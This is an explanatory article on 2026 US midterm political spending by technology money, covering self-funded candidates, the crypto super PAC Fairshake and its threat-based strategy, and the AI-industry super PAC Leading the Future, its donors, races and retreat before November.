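Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, was the largest self-funder of 2026 whose wealth arguably came from technology. He made his money by founding a biotechnology company that develops drugs, so he counts as a technology billionaire only under a broad definition. He briefly co-led the Department of Government Efficiency with Musk and left just after Trump's inauguration. Trump endorsed him in February 2025, hours after he launched his campaign.

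By mid-October, Ramaswamy's campaign had reported spending $51.2 million and owed him $41.3 million in loans. His opponent Amy Acton, a doctor who had run the state health department, had spent $26.3 million since her primary (Prokerala's *Indian-American Ramaswamy's campaign owes him $41.3 million* (2026)). Outside groups also spent heavily. The Times Leader's *Democrat Amy Acton defeats Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio governor's race* (2026) put the total spent against Acton at more than $100 million, at least $5 million of which came from Musk. Acton won by nearly eight points, according to *Ohio handed Vivek Ramaswamy the humiliation he deserved. Good riddance* (2026), an opinion piece on a local news site.

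Ramaswamy's wealth became an issue in the campaign. Acton said that Ohioans needed someone fighting for them, "not the self funding billionaires", while Ramaswamy replied that he believed in celebrating success and had not been born rich (Quartz (2026)). It is hard to say how many votes the self-funding cost him, if any, because it was also a bad year for Republicans, and members of both parties condemned an advertisement he ran in the last month, in which Acton's estranged mother accused her of lying about her childhood.

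AI came up in the Ohio race between Amy Acton and Vivek Ramaswamy mainly in debates over data centers. The two sides differed on power bills, on protecting the environment and on how hard Ohio should try to attract technology companies, according to *Amy Acton beats Vivek Ramaswamy, defying GOP attack ad* (Skinner, 2026).

Saikat Chakrabarti ran for the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. He made his money as an early employee of the payments company Stripe and was later chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He put around $8.8 million of his own money into the campaign and reportedly paid canvassers $45 an hour. He came third in the June primary with 14.9%, behind state senator Scott Wiener (41.3%) and city supervisor Connie Chan (28.6%), and missed the November ballot (Barmann (2026), in *Chakrabarti Concedes Race for SF's Congressional Seat*).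 Barmann attributes the loss to Chakrabarti's lack of name recognition and local political experience, and notes that Ocasio-Cortez did not endorse him.

Chakrabarti used his technology fortune to attack the industry from the left. According to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*, he suggested that Wiener would end up beholden to Big Tech, even though Wiener had written SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that many technology investors fought. Wiener won the seat in November.

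By September 2026 a record 69 candidates for federal office, including these two, had each spent more than $1 million of their own money, and about two-thirds had already lost, according to NOTUS's *Self-Funders Are Still Terrible at Getting Themselves Elected* (2026). Most of the candidates it describes did not get rich in technology. David Trone, for example, made his fortune selling wine. He spent about $25 million and lost a Maryland primary by seven points.

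### Why self-funded candidates usually lose

Researchers and journalists have counted self-funders in different sets of races. *Campaign Spending and Spurious Correlations* (Brown, 2009) covers nominees for governor. Sultan and NPR (2019) counted candidates for federal office, and Poynter (2010) reported the National Institute on Money in State Politics' count for state races.

| Candidates counted | Years | Share who won | Source |
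|---|---|---|---|
| Nominees for governor who put in $50,000 or more | 1998–2006 | 24% | Brown |
| Nominees for governor who put in $1 million or more | 1998–2006 | 20% | Brown |
| Federal candidates who put in $500,000 or more | 2012 | 24% | Sultan |
| Federal candidates who put in $500,000 or more | 2016 | 12.5% | Sultan |
| House and Senate candidates who paid at least half their costs | 2016 | about 25% | NPR |
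| House and Senate candidates who paid at least half their costs | 2018 | 18% | NPR |
| Self-financed candidates for state office | nine years to 2010 | 11% | Poynter |

Low win rates are unsurprising in counts that include primaries, because most candidates in a crowded primary lose. Brown's figures are more informative, because a major-party nominee wins about half the time on average. But his sample is small. Only 15 races had exactly one candidate who put in $1 million or more, so a 20% win rate means three winners.

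Brown also estimated how spending related to votes in all 134 elections for governor in those years, allowing for incumbency and the state's usual politics. Money from donors was associated with a higher vote share. Its estimated effect was about six times that of the candidate's own money for Democrats and about twice for Republicans, and the effect of candidates' own money was too small to distinguish from zero.

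If advertising won the votes, it should not matter who paid for it, so Brown concludes that most of the link between money and votes comes from donors picking good candidates. Donors avoid people they expect to lose, so a candidate who can raise money is probably already strong, while a self-funded candidate may simply have failed to attract donors. In the last reporting period before the Ohio election, Acton raised $3.9 million and Ramaswamy $1.5 million. Ramaswamy does not fit the theory perfectly, because he had raised $19.8 million in 2025, a state record (Washington Examiner's *Ramaswamy takes $10 million ad buy after dwarfing Democrat competitor in fundraising* (2026)).

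The result probably understates how much a candidate's own money can help. Brown says candidates may contribute more of their own money when they are struggling, which would make the money look useless even if it had saved them from a worse defeat. His argument also applies to Thiel's candidates. A super PAC with one main donor shows what one person thinks of a candidate, which is much weaker evidence of support than thousands of separate gifts.

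Inexperience is another explanation. The political scientist Jennifer Steen, who wrote a book on self-financed candidates for Congress, told The American Prospect that campaigning is a skill that takes practice. Voters may also react to the self-funding itself. In an experiment in *Self-financed candidates and how voters perceive them*, partisans thought less of candidates after learning that they had paid for their own campaigns, but independents rated them above traditional candidates.

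In *Billionaire Politicians*, Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts identified 198 direct elections with a billionaire candidate and found that the billionaire won 158 of them (80%). They suggest that personal wealth and ownership of media companies help. But their sample covers the whole world, includes billionaires who won several terms, and counts candidates whether or not they paid for their own campaigns. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a first-time candidate in Ohio can win by spending their own money.

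Self-funders who win are not necessarily more independent of donors, although the Supreme Court relied on that idea in 1976. *Self-Funding of Political Campaigns*, a study of members of Congress, found that self-funders' votes were significantly more sensitive to contributions from the interest groups those votes affected. Many self-funders lend their campaigns the money and hope to get it back. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2022, winners have been able to repay any amount of these loans with contributions made after the election, when donors already know who won.

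Only 3.7% of American billionaires have sought or held formal office, compared with 36.4% in China, according to Krcmaric and Nelson in Good Authority's *Trump is filling his cabinet with billionaires* (2024). They think the very rich in democracies can usually get the policies they want more easily in other ways, without campaigning, public scrutiny or conflict-of-interest rules.

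## The crypto industry's super PAC as a model

Donors can pursue one particular law without having a party or candidate of their own. In 2023 a few cryptocurrency companies and investors began funding Fairshake, a super PAC that works in both parties solely to get rules that suit the crypto industry. At the time, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, was suing two of Fairshake's main funders.

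AI donors are closely following this approach, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that Leading the Future and Fairshake share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and a major funder, Andreessen Horowitz.

### How Fairshake worked in 2024

Fairshake had raised $202.9 million by the middle of 2024, nearly three-quarters of it from four sources, according to *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024), a report by Public Citizen, a consumer group hostile to the crypto industry. The crypto exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple had each given about $45 million, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz $44 million between them, and the trading firm Jump Crypto $15 million.

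The group and its backers then made sure people knew about it. According to Rowe's *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake* (2024), Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz and Coinbase gave $25 million each in the days around President Biden's veto of a crypto bill, and news reports put the group's balance at $161 million. Sludge's *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (2024) noted that Fairshake's website featured articles about its "colossal war chest". Any member of Congress could see that the group had money for many more races than it had entered.

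Its first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic House member running in California's Senate primary in March 2024. Fairshake spent about $10 million against her, and she lost to Adam Schiff. Porter was a strong supporter of financial regulation, but she had taken no real position on crypto, according to Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*

Sherrod Brown was a more obvious target. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted stricter crypto rules and was running for re-election in Ohio, a state that Trump carried by 11 points. Defend American Jobs, Fairshake's arm for Republicans, spent $40.1 million on the race. Follow the Crypto's *Ohio Senate election* page lists all of it as support for his opponent, Bernie Moreno, so a search for spending against Brown would miss it. Brown lost by less than four points. Trump's margin probably explains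 most of his loss, but Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as committee chair, told a crypto conference that the industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate. Fairshake wants to frighten other lawmakers, and that only requires them to believe Scott's claim.

The advertisements, including one for Jim Justice, a Republican Senate candidate in West Virginia, did not mention crypto. Those against Porter made unflattering claims about her on other subjects. This makes sense, since a Federal Reserve survey found that only about 7% of Americans held or used crypto in 2023. The attack ads only had to give voters a reason to dislike a candidate, because politicians could learn from the news why the money had been spent. A former Coinbase employee told the journalist Charles Duhigg that the aim was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection", according to Axios' *Silicon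 Valley's political muscles* (2024). Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of Coinbase, wrote on X, "Attacking crypto means risking your seat."

Jon Tester's case suggests how a lawmaker could avoid Fairshake's opposition. Like Brown, Tester was a Democratic senator and crypto skeptic seeking re-election in a state that Trump had won. In March 2024, Fairshake's spokesman, Vlasto, said the group had not decided whether to support or oppose either man. Tester later voted for legislation the industry wanted. By August, when Fairshake announced that it would spend against Brown, it had said nothing further about Tester's race in Montana. Tester may have had other reasons for his vote, because a Democrat in Montana gains by disagreeing with a Democratic president.

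Fairshake promised to spend $25 million supporting 18 House candidates, nine from each party. Protect Progress, its arm for supporting Democrats, spent about $10 million each on Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, who had both voted for a crypto bill in the House. Public Citizen found that the industry got the result it wanted in 36 of 42 primaries. Fairshake later claimed to have won 91% of its 2024 races.

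That record exaggerates Fairshake's power. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" strategy of spreading fairly small sums across races that the favored candidate was going to win anyway. Mueller also found that the pro-Israel group AIPAC, its super PAC or its employees spent money in 61 of the 65 races that Fairshake and its arms entered. A person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told her that it entered some races "to get the headline". Fairshake denies taking cues from AIPAC, and some overlap was inevitable because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates.

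The three committees made about $133 million in independent expenditures in total, based on the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025). Fairshake still held $64.2 million at the end of 2024, so it could immediately threaten the next Congress.

Backing candidates from both parties let Fairshake offer every lawmaker the same deal, but it also annoyed people in both parties. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, broke with the group over its spending in Ohio, and Republicans complained about its help for Democrats Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin.

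### The crypto laws that followed

Lawmakers also have to know what Fairshake wants from them. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group backed by Coinbase, grades members of Congress, and Fairshake has used the grades to decide whom to support or oppose. Chris Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat running for the Senate, had voted against two crypto bills in 2024. His grade rose from F to A within eight months in 2025, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026).

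In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. In the House, 102 Democrats voted for it. The House also passed the CLARITY Act, which would define how the government regulates other digital assets, with 78 Democrats in favor. The Senate Banking Committee did not approve that bill until May 2026, with all 13 Republicans and only two Democrats in favor, and in June it still had no date for a floor vote, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto PACs are helping Senators win US primaries* (2026).

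Factors other than Fairshake's spending could also have produced these votes. Fortune (2024) recalled that members of both parties were working on crypto bills in 2020 and 2022, before the collapse of the exchange FTX stopped the effort. Trump had become a champion of the industry, and his family had invested in it. Industry advocates credit pro-crypto voters rather than the industry's money, though the Federal Reserve's 7% figure makes that less convincing.

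The House votes also suggest that Brown's defeat was not decisive. In May 2024, six months before he lost, 71 House Democrats voted for an earlier bill on the same subject as the CLARITY Act, which later got only seven more Democratic votes. If fear of Fairshake influenced these members, it had mostly done so by May 2024, after Porter's defeat but before the large general election spending.

*Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how crypto money affected 212 House Democrats' votes on the GENIUS Act. Each additional $1,000 was associated with 0.2% higher odds of voting yes. That compounds to about 22% for $100,000, but four-fifths of the Democrats received less than that, including about a fifth who received nothing. More conservative Democrats, and those from districts with more rich households or more Hispanic residents, were also more likely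 to vote yes. The researchers connect the Hispanic share to claims that crypto makes it cheaper to send money abroad. Donors may also have picked members who already agreed with them, which would produce the same link between money and votes even if the money changed no votes.

A member's margin of victory made no difference, which is weak evidence against the theory that members voted out of fear for their seats. A super PAC can also attack the holder of a safe seat in a primary, as Fairshake did to Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush. The bigger limitation is that Ferguson and colleagues counted only money that donors gave or spent, so a member who got nothing and voted yes to avoid an attack would look like someone the industry had not influenced.

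### Influence from money that nobody spends

Economists have long wondered why industries contribute so little to campaigns compared with what they get from government. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) uses sugar as an example. Federal protection was worth about $1 billion to American producers in 1998, while sugar committees contributed $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. Earlier models mostly treated a contribution as a deal between the donor and the recipient. Chamon and Kaplan's model also includes the recipient's opponent, whom the donor could fund instead.

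Suppose an industry group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses to support its policy. By agreeing, she gains $2,000 and avoids $10,000 in spending against her, so the offer moves her as much as a $12,000 gift. The weaker candidate faces the same threat, but his rival gets $2,000 even if he agrees, so the offer is worth $8,000 to him. The group gets $20,000 worth of support for $2,000, and the other $18,000 is hidden because it comes from threats the group doesn't have to carry out.

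The model also predicts where such a group will spend. Let *m* be the most that it can put into one race. In the simplest version of the model:

| Type of race | What the group pays | Support it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Nothing | Worth *m* from each candidate |
| Lopsided | *m* to the favorite | Worth 2*m* from the favorite, nothing from the underdog |

In a close race, either candidate might win and spending for the opponent could hurt either one, so the group does best by keeping its money and threatening both. In a lopsided race, a promise from the likely loser is worth little, so the group concentrates on the favorite, who responds to the gift and the threat together.

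Chamon and Kaplan tested this on contributions to House candidates from 1984 to 1990. Committees that gave to both parties, as industry groups usually do, almost never gave to both candidates in one race. They gave candidates who won by wide margins about 1.65 times their average contribution and candidates in close races about 1.2 times. The results fit the model, but a group that only wanted access to future members would also favor sure winners. Successful threats don't appear in FEC records, so the evidence for them is indirect.

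At that time a committee could give a candidate only $5,000 per election, which kept the threats small too. *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org* removed the limit on independent spending. Chamon and Kaplan concluded that this would increase the influence of interest groups, and that the largest groups might even spend less, because threats alone could be enough.

Fairshake's small gifts to safe candidates fit this theory well, but the $40 million it spent in Ohio does not, because in the model a group should not have to spend anything in a close race. The mismatch is probably because candidates in the model know exactly what the group will do, while real politicians have to guess. They may suspect that a group would rather keep its money than punish someone who has already refused. An expensive attack on one senator shows all the others that the group will spend the money. One crypto advocate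 told Mueller that the choice of races was an effort to build "mystique".

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A member of Congress is deciding whether to back a rule that an industry opposes. Backing it would please voters and raise the member's chance of re-election by 1 percentage point. An attack by the industry's super PAC would lower that chance by 10 points, and the member thinks there is a 15% risk of one. The expected loss is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points, which is more than the 1 point gained, so the member does not back the rule. The member would back it only if the risk were below 1 ÷ 10 = 10%.

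Now suppose that 50 members face the same choice, and the super PAC can afford to attack four of those who back the rule. If all 50 back it, each has an 8% chance of being attacked, and backing it is worthwhile for all of them. If only 20 do, the chance rises to 20%, and they all do better by dropping their support. The dividing line is 40 members, where the chance is 10%. The same amount of money can therefore stop the rule or fail to, depending on what each member expects the others to do. If they all expect the others to give in, the super PAC wins without attacking anyone and keeps its money for the next bill.

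This is why publicity matters so much to the method. A well-known defeat like Porter's makes an attack look more damaging and makes each member more likely to think colleagues will back down.

### What a public defeat does to the threat

Suppose the super PAC attacks someone who then wins. Members might now expect an attack to lose them 5 points instead of 10. At a 15% risk of attack, the expected loss is 0.75 points, so the member in the example backs the rule. The group also has to scare off more members, because backing the rule is now worthwhile if more than 20 members do it, instead of more than 40.

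Fairshake suffered a defeat like this in November 2026, when Brown won Ohio's other Senate seat even though the industry had spent $64 million to stop him. White argues that much of the industry's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear, which has now diminished. That seems right, but even a member who expects to survive a $64 million attack would rather not face one. Brown had softened his position on crypto before the 2026 campaign, so his 2024 defeat may have changed his behavior.

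Brown's case also weakens the threat, because the industry attacked him even after he became friendlier to it. Tester voted for the industry's bill, and Fairshake left him alone. A threat only works if giving in makes an attack less likely. In the example, suppose that members who drop the rule still face a 10% risk of attack, against 15% for those who back it. Dropping the rule then reduces the expected loss from an attack by only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points but loses the member 1 point, so the member backs the rule, even if an attack would do as much damage as before.

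Attacking a candidate who wins can also make an enemy in office. Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026) warned in March that a Democratic House would be much less likely to help an industry that had spent millions to defeat Democrats. Fairshake has some protection because it also helped elect Democrats, including Gallego and Slotkin, who are still in the Senate.

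## Leading the Future: spending for light AI regulation

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as an attempt to repeat Fairshake's success for the AI industry. Its two leaders came from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's strategist, had worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt had been a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign, and his consulting firm, Targeted Victory, has the Republican National Committee as a client. Fortune (2025) reported that they planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

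The network wants Congress to pass one national AI law that overrides state laws. By the summer of 2026 it had helped nominate several candidates who agreed, mostly in safe Republican seats. By October it had lost one of its main donors and was spending little on the races that would decide control of Congress.

### Pledges and receipts

The network's announcements give much larger totals than its filings. At the launch it expected to raise $100 million, according to the Brennan Center. It claimed to have raised more than $125 million in 2025, but its super PACs' filings show about $51 million. It also said that it had about $70 million left at the start of 2026, as Shaw (2026) noted in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*. Since the super PACs had received only about $50 million, at least about $20 million of the claimed cash was either in the nonprofit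 arm or had not arrived.

In April 2026 the network put its total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That was about $15 million more than the 2025 figure. The parent committee alone had received $25 million in the first three months of 2026, all from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, so some of that money had probably already been counted in the 2025 total as a pledge.

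Leading the Future said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first half but never paid the second, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times.

After the election, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) used federal filings to list the main donors: $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from the Brockmans together. These gifts total $75 million, probably close to everything the super PACs had received.

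| Published figure | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | August 2025 | What the founders expected to raise | Brennan Center |
| More than $125 million | End of 2025 | What the network said it had raised | Shaw |
| A bit more than $50 million | End of 2025 | What its super PACs reported receiving | Shaw |
| More than $140 million | April 2026 | What the network said it and its affiliates had raised | Axios |
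| $75 million | November 2026 | Gifts from the four largest donors | Gage |

The smaller donors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway. Conway had broken with Fairshake over its spending in Ohio in 2024, so his support for a group that copied Fairshake's methods is a little surprising.

### The parent committee and its arms

Donors give mostly to the parent committee, which passes the money on to other committees in the network. Two of these are Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. The parent sent each of them $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million in the second. It also sent $3 million to a state committee in Florida in the first quarter. Adding up the receipts of every committee in the network therefore counts the same dollars twice.

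The separate names are useful in a primary. A Democratic voter who looks up an ad's sponsor finds Think Big, which supports only Democrats, and has to look further to learn that the same donors are paying for ads about "MAGA" Republicans.

The parent committee had about $51 million at the end of March and $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The $20 million it gave to the two arms accounts for the whole drop, so it can't have taken in much new money that spring.

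The nonprofit, Build American AI, tries to improve public opinion of AI, on the theory that people who use AI every day worry about it less. It and the super PACs planned to spend a combined $140 million on the 2026 elections, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. The $75 million from the main donors would cover only a little over half of that.

### The case for a national law, and the critics

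Supporters of the network argue that AI will make the country richer, that differing state rules favor large established companies, and that slow progress in the United States helps China. Collin McCune, who handles government affairs for Andreessen Horowitz, wrote at the launch that without the right policies the country risked "ceding the future of AI". Moffatt told Fox News that the group supports "pro-innovation candidates who understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI".

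Vlasto has denied that the group opposes state laws on principle. In a CNBC interview that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished, he said it had supported New York's RAISE Act, which puts safety duties on the largest AI developers. The network nevertheless spent millions against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the bill. It could accept the final law and still oppose Bores, who had resisted an industry campaign to weaken the bill and wanted a stronger law. CNBC also found that Leading the Future and its main rival, the Anthropic-backed network Public First, agree on some guardrails, such as protecting children online. They disagree most about whether a federal law should override state laws.

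A national law's effect on the public depends on what it replaces the state rules with. The White House proposal of spring 2026 would probably replace them with little, since it would have Congress override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome" standard. Moffatt and Vlasto said in a joint statement that their framework should protect "the safety of users, families, and communities", but they did not list any duties for developers.

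Critics mostly object to who is paying. The Campaign Legal Center argues that a very small group of companies, executives and investors is drowning out everyone else on rules that will determine its profits. Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance group End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune that the donors "are expecting a return on that investment". Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that technology workers help fund, argued in Common Dreams that Democrats should refuse donations from an industry that was helping defeat other Democrats in their primaries.

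It would be odd for three households to supply nearly all the money behind the campaign for a single national law, even though that law might well be better policy than fifty state ones.

### How the network picked candidates

Retirements and a redrawn map left Texas with many open congressional seats in 2026, most of them safe for one party, and American Mission concentrated on these. The Tribune's figures go through late February for Chris Gober and through mid-March or later for the others.

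| Republican candidate | American Mission's spending | Result of the March primary |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober | $747,000 | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann | $511,000 | Won |
| Jace Yarbrough | Almost $130,000 | Nominated after the runner-up withdrew |
| Tom Sell | $579,000, all after the first round | Led with 40% and went to a runoff |

Gober, who had been the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, got the most help. American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf, which could have made a real difference in an open primary where few voters knew the candidates.

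Sell's case is much weaker evidence. American Mission began spending on his race only after the first round, in which he won more than twice the vote of any opponent. Fox News still listed him among the four Texans the group had supported who "won or advanced to the runoff", although he had advanced without its help.

In North Carolina, the network spent a six-figure sum supporting Laurie Buckhout, who won a crowded Republican primary. In Illinois, it spent more than $1 million to help former congresswoman Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary, but Jesse Jackson Jr., another former member of Congress it backed there, lost. In May, it spent $1.1 million on two Republicans in Georgia, who both won nominations for safe seats. Axios noted that the network did better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones.

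Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that "the strategy is to elect kindred spirits", meaning that the money goes to people who already agree with the donors and is not meant to change anyone's mind. That fits the Texans, whose campaign websites already promised to cut AI regulation or to beat China on AI. A high win rate is therefore not a direct measure of influence, because some of these candidates would have won anyway and voted the same way. Roberts also pointed out that new members have little say over which bills move.

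The network had a different reason to support sitting Democrats. It endorsed Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Sam Liccardo of California, who are friendly to business, but also Yvette Clarke of New York, who has proposed new federal rules for AI systems that affect housing, jobs and credit. Clarke sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles technology bills, so the network may have cared more about having her goodwill when Congress considers a national law than about her proposals. The network also does not oppose federal rules in principle.

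Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center thinks the money affects members who never receive any. He told the Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends this much, and may be afraid of angering it. The attack on Bores, who lost his primary in June, was the clearest warning that legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input should expect the same treatment. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) said that such strategies are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians".

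### Advertisements that leave out AI

Voters usually could not tell from the advertisements that the sponsor cared about AI. American Mission's advertisement for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". The advertisement for Steinmann promised that she would advance "American innovation", back the police and make life more affordable. Super PACs that want stronger AI rules, with names like Jobs and Democracy PAC, did much the same in Texas. The Tribune found that most advertisements from AI-linked groups did not mention the technology.

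Fairshake had also run advertisements that didn't mention its own issue, but for a somewhat different reason. Few voters cared about crypto, whereas many have a view on AI, often a hostile one. An advertisement praising a candidate for supporting data centers might have lost that candidate votes.

The network disputes that the public is hostile to AI. In May 2026 it commissioned an online poll of 1,000 registered voters from RMG Research, a firm founded by the pollster Scott Rasmussen. The poll found that 52% expected AI to have a positive effect and 36% a negative one. The question was broad, and a person who expects AI to do good overall can still oppose a nearby data center or want tighter rules. A rival poll, paid for by Guardrails Alliance, found that about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC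 had backed, though people are often bad at predicting what would change their vote. Still, the network's own advertisements suggest that it did not expect AI to be a winning issue with primary voters.

### Payments through Delaware companies

The two party arms have also hidden which firms make their advertisements. American Mission reported paying 94.4% of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported paying 96.8% to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertising. The companies' official addresses are mail centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

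*Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* explains the complaint that the Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC on May 5, 2026. The payments then totaled a little over $10 million. By late October they had passed $30 million, according to an analysis in The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. Bot Mutiny gives $17.4 million for American Mission and $21.3 million for Think Big, which would total almost $39 million.

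The super PACs pay these companies, so the arrangement conceals the pollsters, consultants and advertising firms that do the work, but not the donors. The Center suggests that those firms might want to stay hidden because many work for only one party, whose clients could object to their working for a bipartisan group, and because some might dislike being known as opponents of AI regulation.

A committee does not normally have to list its contractor's subcontractors, so the complaint depends on whether Summit Ridge and Lantern are real contractors. The Center thinks they exist only on paper, because it doubts that two new companies with no public presence could provide everything from polling advice to television production. That is a reasonable inference, but the Center has not seen the contracts. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The FEC cannot settle the question while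 it lacks a quorum.

The practice also occurs outside AI. The Center filed similar complaints against Lead Left PAC, which intervened in Democratic primaries, and the campaign of Brandon Herrera, a Republican running for Congress in Texas.

### Pressure from both parties

Leading the Future hired strategists from both parties so that it could work with whichever one held power, as Fairshake had. Republican donors soon had an alternative in Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by David Sacks. It planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and help or oppose them accordingly. Leading the Future could not adopt that test and still work with Democrats.

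Leading the Future's choice of Republican candidates showed little hostility to Trump. In the spring it pledged $1.5 million to three candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, two of whom Trump had already endorsed.

Democrats came to regard the network as a liability. In April, advocacy groups urged some Democrats to refuse its support. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign staffers asked party leaders to do the same, according to Yildirim (2026). Yildirim's article, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, describes any association with the group as almost poisonous to candidates.

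### OpenAI distances itself

The Brockmans' gift caused trouble inside OpenAI, where some employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. Greg Brockman said he had given the money as a private individual, and he told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

On June 1, 2026, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had not given money to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. It also said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The Campaign Legal Center's September report still named OpenAI among the AI developers and individuals whose gifts make up the report's $180 million total. The large OpenAI-linked gift to Leading the Future came from the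 Brockmans personally.

OpenAI's statement is about money for elections, but the company also pays for other advocacy. Yildirim cites a report that OpenAI is one of several backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, which will work with local politicians on data center standards and try to prevent bans on construction.

About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits pressure from employees, and Guardrails Alliance has claimed that pressure from inside and outside the company worked. The pressure probably mattered, but Brockman may have had doubts earlier. The network had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, so the payment was already more than two months late when he wrote to staff.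 In July, a group of employees said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans had given to the other side.

In an interview with Politico in early October, Sam Altman said that the AI industry's spending on the midterms was clearly not working, according to InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview. He thought that political spending would not make people feel better about AI, and that the industry had to address what really worried them. He also distanced himself from the investors who fund Leading the Future. Altman no longer gives to political candidates, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of the same interview.

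Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, presented Altman's remark as an admission of failure. It was one by Altman's standard, which was whether the public had come to like AI more. But Fairshake's method depends on politicians' fear of being attacked, and an unpopular industry can still pay for attacks. Altman's remark doesn't show whether the spending was working that way.

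OpenAI had also begun to move away from the policy Altman was describing. By September, it was backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI developers, while the network that OpenAI's president had helped found was still campaigning against candidates who wanted stricter rules.

### The retreat before November

Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept's analysis of federal records (Sledge, 2026). Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to competitive races in the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in its accounts. About 31% of that spending, or $2.3 million, went to competitive races, all of it for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who lost in November.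 Stan (2026) called this the AI super PACs' biggest general election bet.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centers and AI systems "that no one asked for". A spokesman for Public First, a rival group, said that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were leaving. The claim about its backers was exaggerated. The Brockmans had stopped giving, but Andreessen and Horowitz, who had given twice as much, had not publicly withdrawn.

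Public opinion is a good explanation for the retreat, but it may not be the only one. A group that wants friends in both parties has little to gain from a race that could decide control of Congress, because helping one side makes an enemy of the other. Helping a friendly candidate win the primary for a safe seat is much cheaper. Public First also spent only $1.1 million on the general election by October 26, though its super PACs had far less money to begin with. The Intercept's count would also exclude any Build American AI advertising that promoted AI without naming a candidate.

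The donors could still use the unspent $34 million as a threat to the next Congress. But it is only about half of what Fairshake had left after the 2024 election, and Leading the Future's opponents can now point out that the group chose to keep the money when the general election came.

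## Public First and other donors: spending for stronger AI rules

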